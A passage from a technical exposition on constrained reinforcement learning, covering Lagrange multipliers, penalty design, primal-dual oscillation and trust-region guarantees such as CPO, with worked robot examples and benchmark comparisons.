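At b = 0, Slater's condition fails and no finite multiplier exists. For λ ≥ 0.2, the dual function is d(λ) = 6 + 0.4/λ, which approaches OPT(0) = 6 as λ grows but never reaches it. In the original example with two speeds, the true multiplier stays at 0.4 for every budget between 0 and 10, and only the crude bound 1/((1−γ)ζ) grows as the slack shrinks. A large bound therefore does not show that obeying the constraint loses much return. Vaswani and colleagues prove that guaranteeing zero violation takes more data when the slack is small.

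### The cost of a safety margin

A designer who cannot measure the cost precisely may train the agent on a smaller budget, b − ε, so that small errors do not break the real one. The supporting line from step 3 shows that this margin costs at least λ*ε in return:

OPT(b) − OPT(b−ε) ≥ λ*ε

An upper bound comes from mixing the best policy for budget b with a safe policy π̄ whose slack is ζ. If the agent follows π̄ with probability ε/ζ, its expected cost falls by at least ε below the budget. Its return falls by ε/ζ times the difference between the two policies' returns, so for ε up to ζ,

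OPT(b) − OPT(b−ε) ≤ (ε/ζ) [OPT(b) − V_r(π̄)] ≤ ε/((1−γ)ζ)

Bai and colleagues bound the return lost to their safety margin in this way. In the fast/slow example, lowering the budget from 5 to 4 reduces the best return from 8 to 7.6, a loss of 0.4. The lower bound on this loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the mixture bound is (1/5) × 2 = 0.4, so both are exact. The crude version allows a loss of up to 2.

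With three actions the two bounds differ. Starting from a budget of 8, where the best return is 9.6 and λ* = 0.2, the losses are as follows:

| New budget | λ*ε | Actual loss | Mixture bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The multiplier predicts the loss exactly as long as the budget is at least 5. Below 5, the robot has to replace medium steps with slow ones, which loses more reward per unit of cost saved. A multiplier measured at the current budget can therefore seriously underestimate the loss from a large budget cut.

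The supporting line also limits how much return an agent can gain by exceeding the budget. If a policy exceeds the budget by v, its return is at most OPT(b) + λ*v. Jain and colleagues use this to bound the violation. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that suboptimality plus C times the violation is at most β, for some C above λ*. A policy with violation v has suboptimality of at least −λ*v, so (C − λ*)v ≤ β, and the violation is at most β/(C − λ*). With C = 2, λ* = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the agent exceeds the budget by at most 0.0625.

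With several constraints, each multiplier measures how fast the best achievable return rises as one limit is loosened. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding each of several obstacles with 99.9% probability. The multiplier was smallest, at 1.128, for an obstacle that was easy to go round, and largest for one near the goal that required a considerable detour. Removing the obstacle with the largest multiplier and retraining the agent improved the reward most, and removing the one with the smallest improved it least. The theory does not guarantee this ranking, because for a change as large as removing an obstacle, the multiplier gives only an upper bound on the gain.

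The same paper derives a budget small enough to make unsafe behaviour rare over a whole run. Let the cost be 1 for each step in an unsafe state. The probability of any unsafe step up to time T is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step, and V_c weights each of those by at least γᵀ. A budget of γᵀδ therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step up to T at or below δ. For a 1% risk over 50 steps at γ = 0.9, this gives a budget of about 0.00005. The slack can't exceed the budget, so the crude bound on the multiplier is at least 190,000. At γ = 0.99 the budget is about 0.006, because later steps are discounted less.

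### What a limited class of policies loses

The results so far assume that the agent can follow any policy. A neural network can represent only some policies, and Paternain and colleagues measure this limitation with a number ε. For every policy π, the network must be able to represent a policy whose action probabilities differ from those of π by a total of at most ε in each state.

Small differences build up over time. Each choice adds a discrepancy of at most ε to those carried over from earlier states, so by step t the two policies' distributions over state-action pairs differ by at most (t+1)ε. Averaging with the discount weights gives a difference of at most ε/(1−γ) in the occupancy measure. Return and cost are 1/(1−γ) times a sum over occupancy, so each changes by at most

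η = ε/(1−γ)²

Now take the best policy for the smaller budget b − η, assuming that some policy can meet it. Its closest match in the class costs at most b and earns at least OPT(b−η) − η. The class therefore loses at most

OPT(b) − OPT(b−η) + η ≤ (1 + λ_η) η

where λ_η is the multiplier at the budget b − η. In the fast/slow example with ε = 0.01, η is 1 and the bound is 1.4. The actual loss is at most 0.04. The class must contain a policy that plays fast between 49% and 50% of the time, and with only one state a wrong action has no effect on where the robot goes next.

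Paternain and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the smallest value of the dual function within the class, but with ε/(1−γ) instead of ε/(1−γ)². *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* has the same formula. The proof omits the factor 1/(1−γ) that converts occupancy into discounted return. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it takes a fatal action, and its network cannot give that action a probability below 0.0005. With two actions, ε is 0.001. At γ = 0.99 the robot earns 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9995), or about 95.3, instead of 100, a loss of about 4.7. There is no cost in this example, so the multiplier is zero, and the published formula bounds the loss by 0.1 when the correct bound is 10.

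A limited policy class can also have a duality gap, because a mixture of two policies in the class may lie outside it. If the robot in the fast/slow example can follow only deterministic policies, it can earn at most 6 within a budget of 5, but the minimum of the dual function is still 8. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (2022) notes that strong duality generally fails for such classes, although the multiplier stays bounded if the class contains a policy strictly within the budget. For strong duality to hold within a class, *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) requires Slater's condition and a set of achievable occupancy measures that is convex once its limit points are added.

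Larger networks do not necessarily solve the problem. Paternain and colleagues point out that most networks in the literature output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. If the best policy steers a robot left of an obstacle half the time and right of it otherwise, a network that outputs a single bell curve centred between the two routes would often steer the robot into the obstacle. In their bridge experiment, Paternain and colleagues made the policy class coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share action probabilities. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

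## When a fixed penalty cannot reproduce a cost budget

Even an agent that optimises perfectly and can follow any policy may miss a budget if the designer replaces the budget with a fixed penalty. In the fast/slow example, the best policy for a budget of 5 plays fast half the time. If the robot plays fast with probability p, its penalised score is

6 + 4p − 10λp = 6 + (4 − 10λ)p

This is a straight line in p, so the best p is 0 or 1 unless the line is flat:

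| λ | Best p | Cost | Return | Compared with the best policy for b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 10 | exceeds the budget by 5 |
| 0.4 | any | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | depends on how the robot breaks the tie |
| above 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | gives up 2 units of return |

The half-and-half policy is optimal only at λ = 0.4, where every other policy is optimal too. A tiny error in the estimated rewards would break this tie and send the robot to one extreme or the other. λ* is also 0.4 for every budget strictly between 0 and 10, so the penalised problem is the same whether the designer wants a cost of 1 or a cost of 9.

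A fixed penalty works for some budgets. In the three-action example, any λ between 0.2 and 0.6 makes the robot play medium, which is the best policy for a budget of 5. For a budget of 7, the best policy mixes fast and medium, which tie only at λ = 0.2. In a finite MDP, the graph of OPT(b) consists of straight segments, and a penalty reliably reproduces only the budgets at the corners. If the robot can choose any speed, as in the earlier example with reward 0.6 + 0.4√x, the graph has no straight segments and each λ has a single best speed. A penalty of about 0.28 then gives a cost of exactly 5.

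### Why strong duality does not help

Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the tie involves failure. A system starts in a safe state with two actions. One keeps it there for no reward, and the other earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. With γ = 0.1, taking the fatal action with probability θ gives a return of 0.1θ and a discounted risk of 0.1θ. If the designer accepts a risk of 0.01, the best θ is 0.1. (This assumes that the system chooses only once. If it chooses again at every step while it is safe, θ must be 1/11.)

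A penalty of 10 arrives one step after the reward, so discounting reduces it to 1 and it cancels the reward exactly. Every θ then scores 0, so a controller that always fails, at ten times the permitted risk, is rated as highly as one that never fails. Any smaller penalty makes certain failure the best choice, and any larger one rules out failure entirely. Ruling out failure would suit a risk budget of zero, which a large enough penalty can enforce in such systems.

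Neither example contradicts strong duality, which guarantees only that the optimal values match. Every policy that ties at λ* satisfies

V_r(π) = OPT(b) + λ*[V_c(π) − b]

A tied policy whose cost is exactly b solves the constrained problem. The other tied policies either exceed the budget or, if λ* is positive, achieve less reward than OPT(b). In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) warn against treating the constrained problem as an ordinary MDP with a fixed multiplier, even the optimal one. This mistake is known as the "scalarization fallacy".

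### What a weighted reward can induce

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes what sounds like a stronger claim, that the desired policy in one problem "cannot be induced by any linear combination of rewards". In this problem, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

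The agent now earns a reward of 1 per step at the base, w₁ in the first region and w₂ in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, so it spends less than a third of its time in at least one region. If either weight is above 1, the agent stays permanently in the region with the larger weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns 1 per step.

Whether the claim is true depends on the meaning of "induce". Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show formally that no weights make the set of best policies identical to the set of constrained optima, so the claim is correct in this strict sense. The fast/slow problem is a simpler case of it. If "induce" only means that the desired policy is one of the best, weights of 1 do induce it, and a proposition in the same paper shows that λ* always does. The strict sense matters more in practice because a learning algorithm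 may return any of the tied policies.

Replacing the weighted sum with another reward would not solve the problem. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so no reward for states and actions can make randomised policies the only optimal ones. However, an agent with memory can also spend a third of its time in each place without randomising, by repeating the cycle base, first region, first region, base, second region, second region.

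### Charging only for cost above the budget

A linear penalty charges for every unit of cost, including the units that the budget permits. The designer can instead charge only for the expected cost above the budget:

maximise V_r(π) − κ max(0, V_c(π) − b)

If κ is greater than λ*, the policies that maximise this score are exactly the constrained optima. For any policy that exceeds the budget,

V_r(π) − κ[V_c(π) − b] < V_r(π) − λ*[V_c(π) − b] ≤ OPT(b)

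The first step holds because the bracketed term is positive and κ exceeds λ*, and the second follows from strong duality. A policy within the budget incurs no charge, so its score equals its return, which reaches OPT(b) only if the policy is a constrained optimum.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove this for problems with a concave objective and a convex constraint. Their proof uses convexity only for the second inequality, which constrained MDPs satisfy anyway. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, states the result without assuming convexity and with a separate weight for each constraint.

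The inequality κ > λ* must be strict, although one theorem in Milosevic et al. also allows equality. In the fast/slow example with κ = 0.4, every policy that plays fast at least half the time scores 8, including the policy that always plays fast. A designer who does not know λ* can choose any κ above the bound 1/((1−γ)ζ), which is 2 here. A larger κ than necessary does not change the optimum.

Other forms of penalty shift the optimum. Suppose the designer charges (κ/2) times the square of the excess. The first tiny bit of overspending is then almost free, so the agent overspends whenever a larger budget would earn more return. In the example it overspends by 0.4/κ, which is λ*/κ. A logarithmic barrier, which adds β log(b − V_c) to the return, makes the agent too cautious instead. The table compares the penalties on the fast/slow problem with a budget of 5:

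| Penalty | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| linear, λ = 0.39 | 10 | 10 |
| linear, λ = 0.41 | 0 | 6 |
| excess only, κ = 1 | 5 | 8 |
| squared excess, κ = 1 | 5.4 | 8.16 |
| logarithmic barrier, β = 0.1 | 4.75 | 7.9 |

A practical drawback of the exact penalty is that it depends on the expected cost of the whole policy. The designer therefore cannot write it as a reward for each step, and the algorithm must estimate V_c to determine whether the penalty applies. If the estimate is 1 too low, the agent can exceed the budget by 1 without being penalised.

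Milosevic and colleagues built a similar penalty into each policy update of a deep learning algorithm, with κ = 30 and a cost limit of 25. After 10 million training steps, the average cost was below the limit on six of eight simulated robot tasks. On the other two it was 53.4 and 37.9. The exactness theorem assumes exact maximisation, which these networks only approximate.

### Adding the multiplier or the accumulated cost to the state

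Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the agent memory by adding the multiplier to the state. During training, the agent learns a policy that maximises the penalised reward for each λ in a range. During use, it keeps adjusting λ. If g_k is the average cost per step in period k minus the permitted average, then

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η g_k)

where η is a step size. The agent thus switches between policies that would each fail alone.

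Adding up the updates shows why the switching works. Starting from λ = 0, the sum of all g_k after K periods is at most λ_K/η, so if λ stays bounded, the average overspending shrinks in proportion to 1/K. For the reward, let B be the largest possible size of g_k. Squaring the update gives

λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k g_k + η²B²

Summing this over all periods shows that the average of λ_k g_k is at least −ηB²/2. The policy used in period k maximises the Lagrangian, so its expected reward per step is at least the constrained optimum plus λ_k g_k. The average reward is therefore at most ηB²/2 below the constrained optimum. The full theorem guarantees that long-run average costs are within their limits with probability one if some policy keeps every average cost strictly below its limit and each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's average costs.

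Suppose the fast/slow robot may incur an average cost of 0.5 per step and updates λ after every step with η = 0.1. It plays fast for eight steps, until λ reaches 0.4. If it plays slow at ties, it then alternates between slow and fast, and its average cost and reward approach their optimal values of 0.5 and 0.8.

The guarantee does not extend to a discounted budget. The robot never makes up for the excess cost of its first eight steps, which matter less and less in a long-run average but carry 57% of the total weight when γ = 0.9. Its discounted cost is about 7.7, above the budget of 5. Starting at λ = 0.4 would avoid most of this excess, but the designer would need to know λ*.

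Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, instead add the cost accumulated so far to the state. If the total cost of a run exceeds the budget, the agent pays λ times that total. They prove that every optimal policy meets the budget on expected cost if λ is at least

(best unconstrained return − best return when no run exceeds the budget) / φ

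Here φ is the budget minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur on runs that stay within the budget. If some policy's cost always equals the budget, φ is zero and no finite λ satisfies the condition.

The theorem guarantees that the policy meets the budget, but not that it earns the highest return possible within that budget. Suppose the robot must commit at the start to a run with return 10 and cost 10 or to one with return 6 and cost 0. With a budget of 5, the threshold is (10 − 6)/5 = 0.8, and above it the robot always picks the second run and earns 6. Choosing by coin toss would earn 8 on average and meet the budget with an expected cost of 5. As λ grows, the method of Jiang and colleagues forces every run to stay within the budget, which is stricter than limiting the expected cost.

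A method from September 2026 keeps a smoothed version of the charge for excess cost. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the accumulated overspending z to the state and change each reward to r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the overspending after the step. The potential Φ is a Huber function:

- Φ(z) = 0 if z is zero or negative
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) if z is between 0 and W
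- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z is above W

Without discounting, the potentials cancel as in reward shaping, and the total over T steps is the original reward minus Φ of the final overspending. This leftover potential is the penalty that enforces the budget, although in reward shaping it was a fault.

The potential can grow without limit, but its slope never exceeds Λ, so no single step has an extreme reward. With a quadratic potential, the penalty for one step would grow with the overspending so far. Yu and colleagues set Λ to twice the upper bound on λ*. An agent that overspends by z in total gains at most about λ*z in extra reward, while the potential subtracts at least Λ(z − W/2), so large overspending lowers its net reward. With W = √T, they prove that regret and total violation both grow no faster than about √T, with high probability, so both are small per step in a long run. However, they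 measure violation in the weak, signed sense.

### Why policies oscillate when the multiplier changes during training

Most practical algorithms are primal-dual methods, and they often oscillate. In the fast/slow example, suppose λ starts below 0.4, so training raises p, the probability of playing fast. Once p exceeds 0.5, the robot exceeds its cost budget and λ rises. When λ passes 0.4, training starts to lower p, but p is still above 0.5, so λ keeps rising. When p gets back to 0.5, λ is still above 0.4, so p continues to fall.

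The cycle persists even with small steps. If each update changes p by η(4 − 10λ) and λ by η(10p − 5), the squared distance from the solution (p = 0.5, λ = 0.4) grows by a factor of 1 + 100η² with each update. The pair (p, λ) therefore spirals outwards until p or λ reaches its limit.

Slow learning makes the swings larger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues applied a primal-dual method to the monitoring problem for 400,000 short runs. In one cycle, the multiplier for the first region passed 1 after about 382,000 runs, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reduces this delay by adding a quadratic penalty whenever the policy exceeds the budget, and keeps the multiplier to remove the bias that a quadratic penalty alone would cause. At the budget, the quadratic penalty and its slope are both zero,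 so the multiplier alone holds the policy there. The method is guaranteed to converge only to an approximate stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

Many guarantees for primal-dual methods apply only to an average of all the policies from training, because the sum of the multiplier updates limits how far the policies exceed the budget in total, but any single policy can still exceed it. To use such a guarantee, the designer stores every policy and picks one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the chosen policy may violate the constraint badly.

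In a small MDP, averaging the occupancy measures turns the mixture into one ordinary policy. This is much harder with neural networks, because averaging their weights does not average their policies.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Last-iterate results guarantee that the final policy itself is close to optimal and close to the budget. Most of them rely on regularisation, which removes the ties. With entropy regularisation of strength τ, the robot in the fast/slow example plays fast with probability

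p = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 0.4)/τ))

Each λ now has exactly one best policy, so a fixed penalty can reproduce a cost budget. At τ = 0.05, λ = 0.4 gives a cost of 5 and λ = 0.469 gives a cost of 2. By Everett's argument, the return is at most τ log|A|/(1−γ) below the best return for the same cost.

A small τ reduces this loss but makes the cost more sensitive to λ. Near λ = 0.4, increasing λ by 0.01 lowers the cost by about 0.025/τ, or 0.5 at τ = 0.05. Suppose the designer repeatedly solves the regularised problem exactly and adds 0.01 times the overspending to λ. At τ = 0.05, each update roughly halves the error in λ. At τ = 0.005, each update overshoots and makes a small error about four times as large, so the oscillation returns. A more accurate answer therefore requires more steps of a smaller size.

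Lu and colleagues also regularise the multiplier, which makes it converge faster but leaves a small bias. If the regulariser is (μ/2)λ², the final policy exceeds the cost budget by about μλ. They then show that when λ changes only slightly, the best policy does too, so the algorithm can update the previous policy once instead of solving each regularised problem accurately.

The number of policy updates depends strongly on the required accuracy. The table shows how many times more updates each method needs to reduce the error tenfold, ignoring logarithmic factors:

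| Method | Increase in updates | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 10 billion | finite horizon only |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1 million | analysed for one constraint |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per multiplier update | about 3,200 | needs an accurate solution for the first multiplier |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate solution each time | 100 | needs an inner loop of policy updates |

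These are upper bounds, and they assume exact values for each policy, not estimates from samples. Ding and colleagues also analyse an "optimistic" method, which takes a trial step before each real one. The number of updates it needs grows only with the square of log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. But the proof requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state and all optimal policies to share the same state-visit frequencies. The rate also depends on a constant that can make convergence very slow in some problems.

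In the experiment, an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating and ended with a policy that violated the constraint. The regularised method's oscillations died down, and the optimistic method barely oscillated. The regularised method earned slightly less reward than the optimistic one.

Even with a last-iterate guarantee, the final policy may violate the constraint by up to ε. Ding and colleagues show that training on a slightly stricter constraint removes the violation while keeping the suboptimality below ε.

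## Guarantees for a single policy update

Trust-region theorems limit how much return a robot can lose, and how far it can exceed its budget, when it replaces one policy with a similar one. A real robot needs these limits during training because it has to run every intermediate policy to collect data for the next update, and a guarantee for the final policy doesn't limit how far the earlier ones exceed the budget.

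### The performance difference lemma

Suppose the robot currently follows π, and let A_r(s,a) be the advantage in return of taking action a once in state s over following π throughout. For any other policy π′ with occupancy measure μ′, the performance difference lemma states that

V_r(π′) − V_r(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ μ′(s,a) A_r(s,a)

The lemma comes from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), and potential-based shaping gives a short proof. If the potential of each state is the return that π earns from there, the expected shaped reward of an action is its advantage. Shaping lowers every policy's return by the expected potential of the starting state, which is V_r(π), so the shaped return of π′ is V_r(π′) − V_r(π). Writing this return as a sum over occupancy gives the lemma.

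The same identity holds for costs, with a cost advantage A_c. If the fast/slow robot's current policy is to always play slow, a single fast step adds 0.4 to the reward and 1 to the cost. A policy that plays fast 30% of the time therefore raises the reward by 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the cost by 10 × 0.3 × 1 = 3.

### Predicting the change from old data

With several states, the lemma requires knowing how often the new policy visits each one, and the robot learns that only by running it. Algorithms therefore use a surrogate, which keeps the new action probabilities but takes the share of time in each state, d(s), from the old policy:

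surrogate change = 1/(1−γ) × Σ d(s) π′(a|s) A_r(s,a)

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return at the old policy, so its error is small for small updates.

The surrogate's error can still allow an update that exceeds the budget. Suppose a robot starts on the warehouse floor and enters the loading dock with probability 0.1 at each step. In the dock it acts carelessly with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1, and then returns to the floor. An update raises the probability of entering the dock to 0.13 and the probability of carelessness to 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost rises from 0.083 to 0.209, but the surrogate predicts only 0.188 because it leaves out the extra carelessness on the extra visits. With a budget of 0.19, the update would be accepted but would exceed the budget by about 0.02.

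*Constrained Policy Optimization* bounds this error in two steps. Let ε be the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's expected advantage, Σ π′(a|s) A(s,a) over a. Replacing the new state shares by the old ones then changes the sum by at most ε times the total difference between them. That difference is at most 2γD/(1−γ), where D is the average share of choices that the update changes in the states the old policy visits. As with limited policy classes, small differences build up over the horizon. Together with the factor 1/(1−γ) in the lemma, this gives

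|true change − surrogate change| ≤ 2γεD/(1−γ)²

In the dock example, ε is 0.1 for the cost and D is 0.036, so the bound is 0.64, about 30 times the actual error.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The algorithm in that paper, CPO, chooses each new policy by solving the following problem:

- maximise the surrogate change in return
- subject to V_c(π_k) + surrogate change in cost ≤ b
- with an average KL divergence of at most δ between the new and old action probabilities.

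The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the policies that satisfy the last condition form the trust region. By Pinsker's inequality, D is then at most √(δ/2). Substituting this into the error bound gives the worst-case cost after an update:

V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1−γ)²

Here ε_C is the ε defined above, computed for the cost. The violations don't add up over training, because each update compares the predicted cost with b itself.

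The return can fall by at most the same expression with the reward's ε. The proof requires the old policy to be one of the candidates, because keeping it gives a surrogate change of zero. If the old policy is already over budget, CPO may have to reject it, and the return can then fall by more than the bound. The paper extends the bound to CPO without stating this condition.

For δ = 0.01, the violation bound depends on the discount factor as follows:

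| Discount factor | Violation bound | Highest possible cost | Bound is uninformative above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 ε_C | 10 | ε_C = 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 ε_C | 100 | ε_C = 0.07 |
| 0.995 | 5,600 ε_C | 200 | ε_C = 0.036 |

The CPO experiments used the last of these discount factors, with budgets from 0.1 to 10. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 10 would have required an ε_C below 0.0018.

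The algorithm does not guarantee that ε_C stays that small. The trust region limits the average change over the states the old policy visits, while ε_C is a maximum over all states. In a state where the robot spends 0.01% of its time, an update can switch completely from one action to another and stay well inside the trust region. If the new action leads to permanent costs, ε_C can approach 100 at γ = 0.99. Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound only slowly, because for a given ε_C, halving the bound requires a δ four times smaller.

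The same paper describes a stricter update that applies the budget to the upper bound on the cost instead of the surrogate, and subtracts the possible error from the predicted return. If the current policy is within the budget, the new policy will be too, and its return will be no lower. However, the steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99, ε_C = 0.01 and one unit of unused budget, the KL divergence could be at most 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the usual δ. CPO allows larger steps but lacks this strict guarantee.

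For neural networks, CPO makes further approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. It estimates the advantages from samples, replaces the return and cost by linear functions of the network's parameters, and replaces the KL divergence by a quadratic one. A line search then checks the estimated constraints. If no policy in the trust region seems to meet the cost limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. In the experiments, it also added a cost for states from which a learned model predicted danger, which offset most of the remaining approximation error.

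In those experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit. A primal-dual method with the same trust region far exceeded the limit on Ant-Circle once the agent had learned to run, because the multiplier rose too slowly. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simpler Point tasks, but it could greatly reduce the return.

### Leaving room below the budget

Later methods try to prevent the surrogate's error from causing a constraint violation. The bound in *Constrained Policy Optimization* doesn't carry over to long-run averages because it grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proves worst-case bounds on lost reward and constraint violation for long-run averages.

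*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an artificial cost to counteract learned cost values that are too low. This reduces the worst-case bound by I, the discounted total of the artificial cost under the new policy, but the bound still contains the factor 1/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.01, the violation term is 14, so an I of 2 would reduce it to 12.

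*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes the shape of the trust region with an algorithm, C-TRPO, that adds a barrier term to the KL divergence. If an update would use a share x of the remaining budget, the term is proportional to −x − log(1−x), which goes to infinity as x approaches 1. With a weight of 1 and δ = 0.01, a single update can use at most about 13% of the remaining budget, so after ten such updates almost a quarter of the budget left at the start still remains. Unlike a fixed barrier penalty, the barrier recedes as the policy approaches the limit and doesn't shift the final optimum.

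With exact costs, every policy in this trust region is safe. The practical algorithm measures x with the surrogate, so the dock robot's error could still occur. The proof of convergence to the best safe policy covers an idealised version that follows the gradient continuously.

### What the penalty methods prove

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, has no bound for a single update. It trains on r − λc and adjusts λ more slowly than the policy. Under standard conditions on step sizes and noise, RCPO converges with probability one to a policy within the budget, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost is itself within the budget. This assumption holds for a robot that can always learn to apply no torque. The theorem doesn't bound how far the final return falls below OPT(b), and the policy may exceed the budget during training.

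Tessler and colleagues also trained RCPO on their six torque tasks, with a limit of 25% on average torque. The final policies exceeded the limit on three of them, by at most 1.7 percentage points. On HalfCheetah, where a fixed penalty of 0.1 had wiped out the reward, RCPO earned 1,547.1. But on Walker2d, RCPO used 25.2% torque and earned 591.6, while an agent with no penalty used 24.6% and earned 3,364.1. The constraint can't explain that loss, because the unpenalised agent already satisfied it.

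Newer penalty methods adjust the penalty to the size of the violation. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, use a linear penalty near the budget and a quadratic one far above it. They prove that violations never increase as the penalty coefficient grows, but they assume that the algorithm finds the global optimum for each coefficient, which neural network training doesn't guarantee.

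Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also add a small bonus for staying below the limit. They state that the optimum is unchanged whenever the penalty factor η is at least λ*, as with exact penalties. But if η is larger than λ*, the bonus for cutting the last unit of cost exceeds the reward lost. In the fast/slow example with a budget of 5, η = 1 and their α = 0.5, the best policy has a cost of 4.54 and a return of 7.82 instead of 8. The bonus therefore acts as a hidden safety margin, which may help explain the low violations in their experiments.

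For CSPO, which adds a quadratic penalty, Belouadah and colleagues prove that when the violation exceeds a certain threshold, a small enough step reduces it. Below that threshold, the reward objective can outweigh the correction.

Convergence results for other methods also concern only the policy the designer finally uses. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) bounds the constraint violation of its output policy by a chosen tolerance, and the policy's suboptimality shrinks like 1/√T over T updates. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends last-iterate convergence to agents that learn from their own experience.

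Safety throughout training requires stronger assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that the policy in every episode meets the budget. The designer must supply a set of policies known to be safe, and the final policy is near-optimal only among the policies the agent can reach from this set through safe updates.

| Method | After one update | At the end of training | Throughout training |
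|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | violation at most √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)² | no convergence theorem | same bound at every update |
| C-TRPO | within budget, if costs are exact | best safe policy, for the idealised version | within budget, if costs are exact |
| RCPO | no bound | within budget | no guarantee |
| CSPO | large violations shrink, if steps are small | approximate stationary point | no guarantee |
| Sampling-based method | within budget, with high probability | near-optimal among reachable policies | within budget, with high probability |

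### Measured returns and violations

Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. The table gives return and cost, averaged over the last 100 training epochs after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. EPO is Gao and colleagues' method.

| Task | CSPO | CPO | C-TRPO | EPO |
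|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 2,755 / 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 5,746 / 13.1 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 1,340 / 12.1 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 20.2 / 24.6 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.14 / 24.2 |

CSPO finished training within the cost limit on all nine tasks, although it used different settings for the locomotion and navigation tasks. It did less well on HalfCheetah, where its reward was 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, compared with 2,749 for C-TRPO at almost the same cost. CSPO also exceeded the limit during training. On Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, it took an average of 2.3 to 7.5 epochs to get back below the limit, depending on the robot and on how sharply the cost responded to changes in the policy.

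Milosevic and colleagues also ran CPO on their eight tasks, and its final cost exceeded the limit of 25 on five of them, by between 0.1 and 8.5. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the theoretical bound would be as low as 8.5 only if ε_C were 0.006. With an ε_C of 0.07, the bound is more than 11 times the largest measured violation. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark adds up cost over an episode, while the theorem uses discounted cost. Measuring ε_C for a neural network is also practically impossible, because it is a maximum over a continuous set of states.

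The largest violation, on CarButton, lasts until the end of training, so it probably doesn't come from the error that the theorem bounds. Once a policy stops changing, the surrogate is exact, and CPO's constraint would force the cost down to the limit. More likely causes are errors in the estimated costs, the other approximations, or a policy that keeps changing.

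## The cost of learning under constraints in an unknown environment

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot rule out that an untried action is catastrophic. To explore, it needs either prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe, or permission to break the constraint for a while. Trust-region methods need one of these too, because they can limit the updated policy's constraint cost only after the agent has run its current policy and measured that policy's cost.

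### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

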